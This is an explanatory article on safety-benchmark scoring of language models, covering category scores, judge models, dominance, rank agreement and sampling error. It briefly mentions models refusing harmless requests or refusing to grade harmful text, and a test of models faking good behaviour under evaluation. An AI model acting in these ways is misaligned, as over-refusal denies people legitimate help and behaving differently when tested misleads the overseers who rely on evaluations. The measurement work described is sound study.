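# Whether any single language model is reliable across all categories of error and harm

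## How language models are scored category by category

Developers and outside researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for many kinds of fault, including giving dangerous instructions, leaking personal data, repeating stereotypes and stating falsehoods. A test suite usually sorts its items into categories, like privacy or self-harm, and scores each model separately in each one. Often no single model scores best in every category.

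In *aiXamine* (2026), Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues ran 121 models through 46 tests in nine areas. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best overall score, 81.8 out of 100, but its predecessor GPT-4o led in privacy, with 91.1 against GPT-5's 69.4. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B led in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and Anthropic's Claude-3.5 led in declining harmful requests. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on nine tests. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best overall score but tied for the lowest score on resistance to manipulative behaviour, at 1.11%.

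This complicates the decision for anyone who must pick one model. A hospital that chooses GPT-5 gets its privacy score along with its other scores, and cannot swap in GPT-4o's. The best choice also depends on the customer. When Deniz and colleagues reweighted their nine areas for six kinds of customer, including a healthcare provider and the maker of a coding assistant, the top model changed in four of the six cases. Whether these results make the models unreliable depends on what "reliable" means and how the scores were produced.

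### From test item to category score

In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University released HELM Safety, a suite of five existing test sets covering six risk categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They ran 24 models on the test sets and described each step.

The test items come from several sources. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the five sets, contains 100 short, plainly unsafe requests written for the test. BBQ, a test of social bias, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions, made by filling templates with different social groups. AnthropicRedTeam consists of 38,961 attempts to draw harmful replies out of a model. More recently, test makers have begun to automate this work. The pipeline behind *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) turns newly legislated AI risks into test prompts, and its latest run added 21 categories. The choice of items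 can change a score substantially. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a study of medical answers, the graders flagged 13.4% of one model's answers as critically harmful on MedQA, a set of clinical cases, but 2.9% on PubMedQA, another medical set.

Testers often use only part of a test set. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested five models on five sets. For three of the sets, they removed the easy prompts and drew 100 at random from the rest of each. One of these, ALERT, has 14 risk categories, so an even spread would leave about seven prompts per category. They also used a Qwen model to decide which prompts were easy, although one of the five models tested was Qwen3-VL. This filter may keep prompts on which Qwen models do poorly, which would lower Qwen3-VL's scores in particular.

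Next the model answers, and the conditions under which it does so also affect its scores. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' content filters on because users encounter the systems that way, so their scores reflect the combination of model and filter. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, HELM ran those 100 requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text), whereas the test's creators had tried each model under two system-prompt conditions.

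The next step is to mark each answer. BBQ has a correct option for every question, so a program can check for an exact match. A person or a model has to read free-text answers. For XSTest, another of the five sets, two human annotators and GPT-4 did the original marking, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page. People are slow and expensive, so most suites now rely on a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers against written criteria. A moderation model is similar, but it labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. Ma and colleagues used one called Qwen3Guard.

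Judge models agree with people most of the time. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) compared GPT-5's judgments with human ones and found roughly 91% to 96% agreement. The remaining disagreement, roughly 4% to 9%, is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

Kaiyom and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when used as a judge, often refused to grade harmful text. In the worst case, it graded only 72.8% of the answers that a model called DBRX gave to the HarmBench test, while GPT-4o graded all of them. Refusals were most common for the most harmful answers, so dropping the ungraded ones would have inflated the weakest models' scores. Kaiyom and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges and averaged the scores they gave.

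A judge can also be strict about one category and lax about another. *No-Harm-Jury* had several models grade the same medical answers. Gemma3-27B rated social harm at 2.08 times the jury's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rated informational harm at only 0.40 times the average. If a suite relied on Gemma3-27B alone, every model would look worse on social harm, and the models would keep their order in that category only if the judge were equally strict with all of them. Deniz and colleagues scored their whole suite again with two general-purpose judges and found near-perfect agreement, which offers some reassurance. However, they compared averages for whole areas, where many individual disagreements can cancel out.

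Finally the marks become a percentage. If a category has *n* items and each answer gets a mark *x* of 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, then

category score = 100 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

Some judges give marks between 0 and 1, and the formula stays the same. Others count the failures instead. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the answers to 240 HarmBench prompts, and the harm rate was the number of harmful answers divided by the number of prompts, so that lower was better. A harm rate of 4% is a safe rate of 96%. (The researchers had dropped HarmBench's copyright items, partly because even their well-trained comparison models did badly on them. A weak category can vanish from a table this way.)

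Equal scores on different tests need not be equally good or bad, because not every test naturally yields a percentage. One of the privacy tests in *aiXamine* measures the correlation between a model's judgments and people's, which Deniz and colleagues rescale from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1. A model whose judgments have no correlation with people's therefore gets 0.5, or 50 points, whereas 50 points on a refusal test would mean that half the answers failed.

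HELM Safety's overall score was the mean of its five test scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest in November 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues warned that the suite could not certify any model as safe because it did not cover every risk. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, too close together for the suite to separate them well. Different models also continued to lead on different tests. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), a results sheet from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave GPT-5 the best mean in November 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead on BBQ and Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead on two other tests.

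The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which reports scores from the end of May 2026, shows why it is useful to check the individual scores behind a mean. It gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a BBQ score of 0.00. Random guessing among BBQ's three options would score about 0.33, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 half a year earlier, so the zero is more likely to come from a failure to read the model's answers than from a sudden increase in bias. The published mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.87, is the average of its other four scores. Including the zero would lower it to 0.70.

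### Three kinds of test

The suites so far mostly measure whether a model's own answers are safe, so a model could score perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests by refusing every request. XSTest checks for this with 450 prompts that pair unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A model loses marks for refusing the harmless ones. Claude-3.5 had the top *aiXamine* score for declining harmful requests, 99.3, but it also refused about one in three harmless ones.

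Detection tests measure whether a model can recognise harmful content. The model acts as a classifier, and each item has a correct label. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares classifiers on eight sets of harmful and harmless prompts, using macro-F1. The F1 for a class combines two quantities, the share of items flagged as that class that really belong to it and the share of the class that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "harmful" and the F1 for "harmless", so a classifier can't score well by giving every prompt the more common label. If 95 of 100 prompts are harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless is right 95% of the time but finds none of the harmful prompts. Its F1 is about 0.97 for the harmless class and 0 for the harmful one, so its macro-F1 is about 0.49.

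Even models that generally behave well can have trouble detecting harm. *MCBench* (2026) tested whether models that take in text, images and sound could tell if a situation was safe. The best models averaged about 64.5% accuracy, and one of them, Gemini-Flash-2.5, correctly judged only 44% of the unsafe cases of social harm.

A model that behaves well may not be good at detecting harmful content, because the caution that helps it on an answer-safety test can make it decline too often to be useful as a classifier. Kaiyom and colleagues cite work by Balachandran and colleagues in which GPT-4o was about as harmless as its rivals from Anthropic, Meta and Google. When asked to label toxic content, GPT-4o declined 2% of the time, while the Claude, Llama and Gemini models declined 22.5%, 34.4% and 51.9% of the time, respectively.

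Knowledge tests, the remaining kind, measure whether a model states facts correctly. On these tests, a model that is unsure of an answer may be right to abstain, or decline to answer, and a good test treats this differently from a confident mistake. AA-Omniscience, one of the tests that the *AI Index Report* covers, measures this with a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or an abstention.

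The hallucination rate is a poor guide to how many errors a user will see, because it counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30 would have a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%. A model that gets 90 right and 9 wrong and abstains once would have a rate of 9 out of 10, or 90%, although it made one error fewer. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models on a new accuracy benchmark, a much wider range than that of the models' mean scores on HELM Safety.

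Large suites mix these kinds. *aiXamine* counts hallucination as one of its nine areas, alongside refusals and jailbreaks, and one of *DeepSight*'s averages combines two hallucination tests with tests of harmful answers. When no model leads in every area of a mixed suite, part of the reason may be that the model best at refusing is not the one that knows the most.

### The score matrix

All such results fit into a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per category. Each column summarizes a larger table with one entry per answer. For SimpleSafetyTests, the Stanford AIMS Lab publishes the larger table, which covers 100 items and 81 models.

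Each column compares models in one category, but a row compares one model's scores across categories, so a low score in a row may reflect a hard test as much as a bad model. In *DeepSight*, the 14 models averaged 95.0% on a test of whether they fake good behaviour under evaluation and 18.8% on the manipulation test, so Kimi-K2-Thinking's 1.11% on manipulation was an extreme result on a test where every model did badly. One model's results can still vary widely between categories. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 complied with 44% of ethically fraught requests overall, but with 8% of those about trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance.

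Whether one model leads in every category can also depend on how the categories are drawn. Ma and colleagues report that no model came first on all five of their language test sets. Doubao 1.8 led on ALERT, for instance, and Gemini 3 Pro on BBQ. But when they grouped their language results into four broader categories (standard tests, jailbreak attacks, performance across 18 languages, and compliance with regulations), GPT-5.2 led in all four. HELM AIR, a sister suite of HELM Safety, has 314 narrow risk categories. In the May 2026 results that the Future of Life Institute collected, these are grouped into four domains, and GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came first or tied for first in all of them. On XSTest, however, the same model scored 0.46, the lowest of the eight models with results.

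The table below illustrates these patterns with four invented models and invented scores. Each entry is the percentage of answers that a judge marked as safe. The overall score is the plain mean of the row, one of several ways to combine category scores.

| Model (invented) | Self-harm | Privacy | Professional advice | Hate speech | Misinformation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 | 90 | 97 | 96 | 88.2 |
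| B | 92 | 85 | 86 | 91 | 90 | 88.8 |
| C | 99 | 55 | 95 | 99 | 99 | 89.4 |
| D | 88 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 80.6 |

Model C has the best mean and the second-worst privacy score.

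## What "reliable across all categories" can mean

A developer who calls Model C "reliable across all categories" could mean any of at least five things, only some of which are true in the invented table.

| Claim | Exact meaning | In the invented table |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance over all rivals | One model scores at least as well as each other model in every category, and better in at least one | False |
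| Adequacy | One model scores above a stated minimum in every category | True of B at a minimum of 80, false of every model at 90 |
| Rank agreement | The categories put the models in much the same order | Fairly high |
| Evenness | One model's own scores are close together | True of B, false of the others |
| Universal safety | One model meets an acceptable standard in every category, language, setting and use, including untested ones | The table can't settle it |

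### Leading and being good enough

Model C scores highest in four of the five categories, but B beats it on privacy by 85 to 55, so no model dominates all the others. A and C both score higher than D in every category, so anyone choosing on these scores alone can discard D, whatever weight they give each category. (B does not dominate D, which scores 95 on misinformation to B's 90.) A, B and C form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates.

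In practice, the frontier can be small. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) computes it for three collections of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. In the largest collection, which covers five kinds of task, only 3 of 35 models were on the frontier. In the other two, 5 of 8 models and 3 of 12 were on it. The votes measure which answers people prefer, not how safe the answers are, but they show that "no model leads everywhere" can be true even when most models can be ruled out.

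Shan and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model must score higher in every category to dominate another. They reason that if two models tie in the only category a user cares about, the user can't rule out either one based on the scores.

A model is adequate if it meets a minimum score in every category, regardless of how other models score. Model B's lowest score is 85, so it is adequate if the minimum is 80. No model is adequate if the minimum is 90, because none scores above 85 on privacy.

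A model can therefore lead in every category and still be unsafe in one of them. If C and D were the only models on the market, C would lead in all five categories, even though 45% of its privacy answers would be unsafe. A model can also be adequate in every category without leading in all of them. Suppose one model scores 97 on self-harm and 95 on privacy, and another scores 95 and 97. Each leads in only one category, but if the minimum is 90, both models are adequate in both.

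The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which grades companies rather than models, shows something close to the first case. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of the six domains, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. But no major company received more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

A model can also earn a good overall grade while scoring poorly in one category. On the alignment index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 70 overall, which is rated "Good", but 49 on one dimension, which is rated "Poor" because it is below 50.

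Whether a system counts as adequate depends heavily on how the minimum is set. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test with 12 hazard categories that gives each system an overall grade and a grade per hazard. According to MLCommons, the industry association that runs the test, a "Good" system gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as a reference system. A "Good" system may therefore give violating answers to up to 3% of prompts if the reference system's rate is 2%, and up to 15% if that rate is 10%.

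### Some model for every category, or one model for all

Suppose B had scored 70 on professional advice instead of 86. With a minimum of 80, no single model would be adequate in every category, but each category would still have an adequate model (B for privacy, and A or C for the other four).

The claim that a single model is adequate in every category is much stronger than the claim that every category has some adequate model. The first implies the second, but the second would also be true if different models were adequate in different categories, just as everyone has a mother but not everyone has the same mother.

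The weaker claim is the one that supports combining models. A company that can sort questions correctly could send privacy questions to B and everything else to C, and each question would reach a model adequate for it. If one model were adequate in every category, the company would not need the combination.

If the minimum is 90, though, even the weaker claim fails, because no model in the table reaches 90 on privacy. The company's privacy answers will fall short however it divides the work among these four models. A buyer who knows only that different models lead in different categories cannot tell which of these situations applies, because a model can lead a category and still score below the minimum.

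### Agreement on the order

In the original table, the models rank C, A, B, D on self-harm, professional advice and hate speech. They rank B, A, C, D on privacy and C, A, D, B on misinformation. These orders are fairly similar. A statistic called Kendall's W measures the similarity on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement.

To calculate it, give the best model in each category rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on, then add up each model's ranks. The rank sums are A 10, B 14, C 7 and D 19. Complete agreement would have produced sums of 5, 10, 15 and 20. If the categories had cancelled each other out, every sum would have been 12.5. W measures how widely the sums spread around that average:

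W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n)),

where m is the number of categories, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each rank sum and the average, m(n + 1)/2. Here S = 2.5² + 1.5² + 5.5² + 6.5² = 81, so W = 12 × 81 / (25 × 60) = 0.65. (Tied models require a corrected formula.)

Whether 0.65 is high depends on the number of categories. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the average W for random rankings as about 1/m for m categories, which is 0.20 for five categories and 0.50 for two. A W of 0.50 from a two-category suite is therefore no evidence of agreement. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, accounts for this by comparing each W with the results of 20,000 random shuffles. It also converts W into the average rank correlation between pairs of categories, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where 1 means the same order and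 0 means no relation. For the invented table, this is 0.56.

W can be higher when no model leads in every category than when one does. Suppose C came first in all five categories and A, B and D shared the remaining places so that each had a rank sum of 15. W would be 0.60, lower than in the original table, where no model leads in every category.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, also found in real results that W can be high even when the winner changes. They ranked models in eight test settings by several measures of factual reliability, and calculated both W and an index of how often the winner changed. Ranking by the share of correct answers and ranking by a score that also penalized wrong answers both gave a W of 0.87, but the winner was the same in every setting only with the first measure.

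W also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps, so B's 25-point lead over A on privacy counts for no more than C's one-point lead over A on self-harm.

### Even scores

Evenness concerns a single row of the table. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, who tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks in 22 categories, measure its opposite:

unevenness = standard deviation of the model's category scores / (their mean + 0.1),

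with scores between 0 and 1. The added 0.1 keeps the result from becoming enormous for very weak models. On the raw scores in the invented table, B's unevenness is 0.03, A's is 0.15, C's is 0.17 and D's is 0.18. The gap between a model's best and worst scores, which Fang and colleagues mention as an alternative, gives a similar picture: 7 points for B and between 38 and 45 for the others.

However, Fang and colleagues first adjust the scores for the difficulty of each category, using the average results of ten strong models, and this can reverse the result. A simple version of the adjustment subtracts each category's average from the scores in it. Privacy is the hardest category in the invented table, with an average of 62.5. After the subtraction, A's scores run only from −2.5 to +3.75, while B's run from −5 to +22.5. B was the most even model and is now the least even, because it does well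 on privacy, where the other models do poorly.

Both versions are legitimate. The adjusted one shows whether a model has unusual strengths or weaknesses compared with its rivals. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) is closer to this version, since it compares a model's win rate against other models in one category with its win rate in all the rest. Many models did consistently well, while some had isolated spikes. The raw version seems more relevant to safety, because a leaked medical record does the same damage whether or not every other model would have leaked it.

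Even small differences in raw scores can matter when the scores are high. B scores 92 on self-harm and 85 on privacy, so it fails on 8% of the self-harm items and 15% of the privacy items, almost twice the rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the spread of error rates. It also points out that people do not use all categories equally. Someone who asks B mostly privacy questions will see an error rate near 15%, not the 11.2% implied by its mean score.

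Evenness alone is no recommendation, since a model that scored 20 in every category would be perfectly even.

### Safe everywhere

No number of good scores can show that a model is universally safe, because one bad enough result, even in an untested area, would show that it isn't. B meets a minimum score of 80 in five categories, but the table has no column for weapons, requests in Hindi or conversations that turn dangerous after an hour.

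Ghosh and colleagues likewise say that their results apply only to the stated hazards and uses, and that no evaluation system can guarantee safety. The first version of their test covered single exchanges in English. MLCommons left out hazards that appear only in a longer context or over repeated interactions, and gives bias as an example.

A model that earns a good safety grade can do worse when the test conditions change. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but that every model tested did worse when the prompts were jailbreak attempts involving the same hazards. Test scores alone do not show whether any model could be universally safe.

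### How the categories are drawn

Every claim except universal safety depends on a list of categories. Test makers choose that list, and a different list can change whether any model leads overall.

Splitting categories more finely makes it harder for one model to lead in all of them. At the extreme, every test item is its own category, and each model scores either 1 or 0. A model then leads or ties everywhere only if all its rivals also fail every item it fails. C fails 1% of the self-harm items and A fails 2%, but if A passes even one item that C fails, C no longer leads or ties everywhere. In *GENEB* (2026), a test of models trained on genetic data, for example, the top model had the best score on only 20 of 100 tasks, and 15 other models shared the remaining wins.

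Merging has the opposite effect. If all the categories become one, each model has a single score, and there is always a leader or a tie. In the invented table, B's lead over C on privacy is so large that B also wins any merged category made of privacy and up to three others. C comes out ahead only when all five are merged.

In a real score matrix, a much smaller change can determine whether one model dominates another. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models compress new text, which tests prediction rather than safety. Four of its 14 categories are general text, five are scientific papers and five are code. Gemma-4-31B beat three models of similar size in every category. It did not dominate Qwen3.5-35B, because it won all the general-text and code categories but tied on biology and lost the other four scientific ones. If science and code had been one category, scored by the plain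 mean of its ten parts, the two models would have tied there to two decimal places, and Gemma-4-31B would have dominated because it was still ahead on general text.

If the items and their weights stay the same, merging categories never removes dominance and splitting them never creates it, because a model that is at least as good in every part is at least as good on average. Splitting can also expose failures of adequacy but can't hide them, since the lowest-scoring part of a category can't score above the category's average. Gemma 3, for instance, complied with ethically fraught requests involving surveillance far more often than with ethically fraught requests overall.

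The number of categories also matters when each one measures something new. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculated the chance that one of two options dominates the other when their scores on m criteria are independent and never tie. Either option is equally likely to win on each criterion, so the chance is 1/2^(m−1). That is 1 in 16 for five categories and 1 in 2,048 for twelve. More models make more pairs, and so more chances for one model to dominate another. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, proved that for a large number n of models with independent scores, it is very unlikely that any model dominates another once the number of categories is well past 2 × log₂(n), which is about 10 for 35 models.

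Real scores are not independent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that dominance becomes more likely when criteria are positively correlated, meaning that a model that does well in one category tends to do well in others. The votes that Shan and colleagues analysed fit this, since independent scores would put about 22 of their 35 models on the frontier on average, but only 3 were there. Shan and colleagues leave open how much their frontiers would change if the categories were labelled differently.

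The overall order of models seems to be more stable than the lead. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the sorting of test items. Even with an error rate of 30%, the new rankings had an average correlation of about 0.96 with the originals. But *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), which compared 49 versions of image models, shows that the top places can change even when the overall order is stable. Rankings based on 50 of its 172 categories had a median correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking, yet typically missed one of the top five models. With only five categories, they typically missed two.

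The meaning of "no model is reliable across all categories" depends on the categories listed, the models compared and, if "reliable" means adequate, the minimum score. GLM 5.1 leads in all four of HELM AIR's domains, but it would no longer lead in every category if XSTest were added to the list.

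## How often chance alone splits the category wins

Even when everyone agrees on the categories, a category score is only an estimate. A self-harm test might use 25 of the many prompts that people could write. A model that would answer 90% of all such prompts safely might pass 24 of those 25, or only 20. When two models are close, chance differences in which prompts the test includes can decide which model wins the category.

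### A model that is better everywhere

Suppose model X answers 90% of all possible prompts safely in each of ten categories, and model Y answers 85% safely. A tester draws a separate set of 25 prompts per category for each model. Ignoring ties, X wins any given category about 70% of the time, so it wins all ten only about 3% of the time (0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). The most likely result is seven wins for X and three for Y, which looks as if each model has its own strengths even though X is safer in every category.

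More prompts make a clean sweep more likely:

| Prompts per category | Typical error in the gap between X and Y | X wins a given category | X wins all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.3 points | 70% | 3% |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 86% | 22% |
| 200 | 3.3 points | 94% | 51% |
| 500 | 2.1 points | 99% | 92% |

The meaning of a seven-to-three split therefore depends on the number of prompts per category. With 25, we would expect that split if X were better in every category. With 500, if X were better in every category, it would lose three or more less than once in 10,000 tests, so the split would be strong evidence that Y is better in at least one.

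Adding categories or rivals makes a sweep less likely. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses results from 56 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The subjects have between 91 and 1,534 questions, with a median of 173. If every subject had 173 questions, X would win about 92% of the subjects but all 56 only about 1% of the time. With more rivals, X would also have to beat the luckiest one in each category.

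### Standard errors

The typical error in a score is called its standard error. If a model passes a proportion p of n independently drawn prompts, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 25) = 0.06, or 6 points, for X and 7.1 points for Y. The standard error of the gap between X and Y is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 9.3 points, nearly twice the true gap of 5 points. A 95% confidence interval for the gap extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it would be about 37 points wide.

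Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number needed. A tester would need about 680 prompts in each category to detect a 5-point gap between X and Y 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap.

The usual formula also fails for small categories with very high scores. A model that passes all 25 prompts gets a standard error of zero, as if its true rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals instead. For 25 passes out of 25, the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%.

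Related prompts cause a further problem, because 100 variations on one question contain less information than 100 separate questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage. BBQ may have the same problem, because its thousands of items come from templates.

### When both models answer the same prompts

Most test suites give every model the same prompts. This helps, because a hard set of prompts lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them less affected. The standard error of the gap becomes

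√(SE_X² + SE_Y² − 2 × r × SE_X × SE_Y),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual prompts. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls from 9.3 points to 6.6. With 25 prompts per category, X then wins a given category about 77% of the time and all ten about 8% of the time. That is better than 3%, but a sweep is still unlikely.

Miller illustrates how chance affects category wins with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual one. Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, while the coding test has 164 and the multilingual test has 250, each in ten languages.

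Few leaderboards publish the correlations needed for this calculation. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores on the same questions is about as large as that of one model's score. Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, such as coding and mathematics, so the rule may not hold as well for safety tests.

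Models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation often adds more error to the measured gap between their scores than the choice of questions does. Averaging many answers to each question can therefore make a test much more sensitive. On the 164-question coding test, if two typical models answered separate sets of questions once each, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different. Using the same questions reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

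Repeated answers do not remove the luck in the choice of prompts, however. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a test's questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Someone choosing a model usually cares about the second, since users will not type the test's own prompts.

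### Twenty models in ten categories

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) reports that no provider led in all ten of its categories, which it calls domains. The study also illustrates the limits of what such a result can establish.

Contreras tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025. A tool called Aymara AI generated 25 prompts per domain from a written safety policy and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 of the 250 prompts because an automated check found inconsistent marking on them, which left 226, or 20 to 25 per domain. A human reviewer agreed with the tool on 93% of a sample of answers. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that sells the tool. Outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly because Contreras did not release the full set of prompts.

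The models' mean scores ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Scores varied more across domains than across models. Models averaged 95.7% on misinformation, where 12 of them scored 100%, but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where the best score was 45.5%.

Contreras tested these differences with analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The result, F, averages about 1 if the groups do not really differ. Across domains, F was 37.37, which would almost never happen by chance. Across models, it was 1.68 (p = .04), meaning an F at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the models did not really differ. When Contreras compared the models in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, no pair differed significantly.

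The first result is strong evidence that some domains were harder than others. The study's full table of comparisons shows that privacy scores were significantly lower than scores in each of the other nine domains. But part of the difficulty comes from how Aymara's policies and prompts define a violation. One privacy prompt asked for song lyrics supposedly from Adele's next album. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed because it presented its invented lyrics as a leak, while Amazon's Nova Premier passed because it added a note that its lyrics were not real.

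The test across models is less informative because it counts differences between domains as noise. It treats a model's ten domain scores as ten measurements of the same thing, although nearly every model scored far higher on misinformation than on privacy. As a result, two models had to be about 41 points apart for the difference to be significant, but the best and worst models were only 34 points apart.

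Contreras attributes the lack of significant differences between pairs of models to having only ten scores per model. But we can detect more differences with the same scores if we first remove the differences in difficulty between domains, using the study's published means and standard deviations. The F statistic across models then rises from 1.68 to about 6.4, and the gap needed for a significant difference falls to about 21 points. On this analysis, the best models clearly did better than the worst. The top six, whose means were within about 3 points of each other, are still too close to separate.

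Neither of Contreras's tests shows whether different models have different strengths. The test across domains checks whether some domains are harder, and the test across models checks whether some models are better on average. Both could give large F values even if one model were the best in every domain.

The lead in a single domain can also depend on one prompt. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best privacy score, with 10 of 22 prompts passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 each passed at least 9, although Grok 3 ranked thirteenth overall. Under the simplest Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, the probability that a model with 10 passes is really better than one with 9 is about 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

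The published figures give weak evidence that the models have different strengths. After we subtract the effects of each model's average and each domain's average, the remaining differences are typically about 13 points, whereas sampling error alone would produce about 8. Some of the excess may be because easy domains leave little room for models to differ. Scores ran from 77% to 100% on misinformation and from 9% to 100% on sexually explicit content. A weak model could therefore be slightly behind in the first domain and far behind in the second, even if the models ranked the same in both.

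### How to test for different strengths

The pattern to look for is what statisticians call a model-by-category interaction, meaning that the gap between models changes from one category to another. There is no interaction if X beats Y by 5 points in every category, but there is one if X leads by 20 points on self-harm and trails by 10 on privacy. If X leads by 20 points on self-harm and by 2 on privacy, there is still an interaction, but X is the better choice for both.

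A table with one score per model and category is not enough to test for this directly, because real interaction and sampling error are mixed together in each score. The tester needs the result for every prompt. One suitable method fits a statistical model of the form

log-odds of a safe answer = model + category + (model × category) + prompt,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of a safe answer divided by the chance of an unsafe one. The prompt term allows for the fact that some prompts are harder than others for every model. If adding the model × category term improves the fit by more than chance would, the models have different strengths or at least different-sized gaps. Using log-odds instead of percentages also reduces the problem of scores bunching up near 100%. NIST demonstrates models from this family, called generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 language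 models.

A simpler check is to split the prompts in each category at random into two halves and see whether the model that leads in one half also leads in the other. A lead that came from luck will often disappear. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) applied a similar check to 33 models, measuring how well each model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.87 between halves, but each model's pattern of strengths across six subject areas typically had a correlation of only 0.16. Most of the apparent strengths and weaknesses in one half did not reappear in the other.

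The tester can also resample, which means drawing a new set of prompts from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and working out the leader again, perhaps thousands of times. A model that leads in 99% of these redraws has a much safer lead than one that leads in 60%. But Bowyer and colleagues found that this method also gives intervals that are too narrow when the test is small, so it cannot make the result reliable in a category with only 20 prompts.

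Simulations can show how much disagreement between categories to expect from chance. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) compared the rankings of 29 models across eight subjects in a difficult knowledge test. The typical correlation between two subjects' rankings was 0.43. Simulated models with a single ability for all subjects produced an average of only 0.68, because some subjects had few questions. Fewer than 1% of the simulations gave a value as low as 0.43, so the real rankings varied more than chance would explain. Comparing 0.43 with a perfect correlation of 1 instead would greatly overestimate the real disagreement.

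The tester must also allow for the number of comparisons. Twenty models form 190 pairs, which makes 1,900 comparisons across ten categories. If no two models really differed, a 5% significance test would still produce about 95 false differences. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

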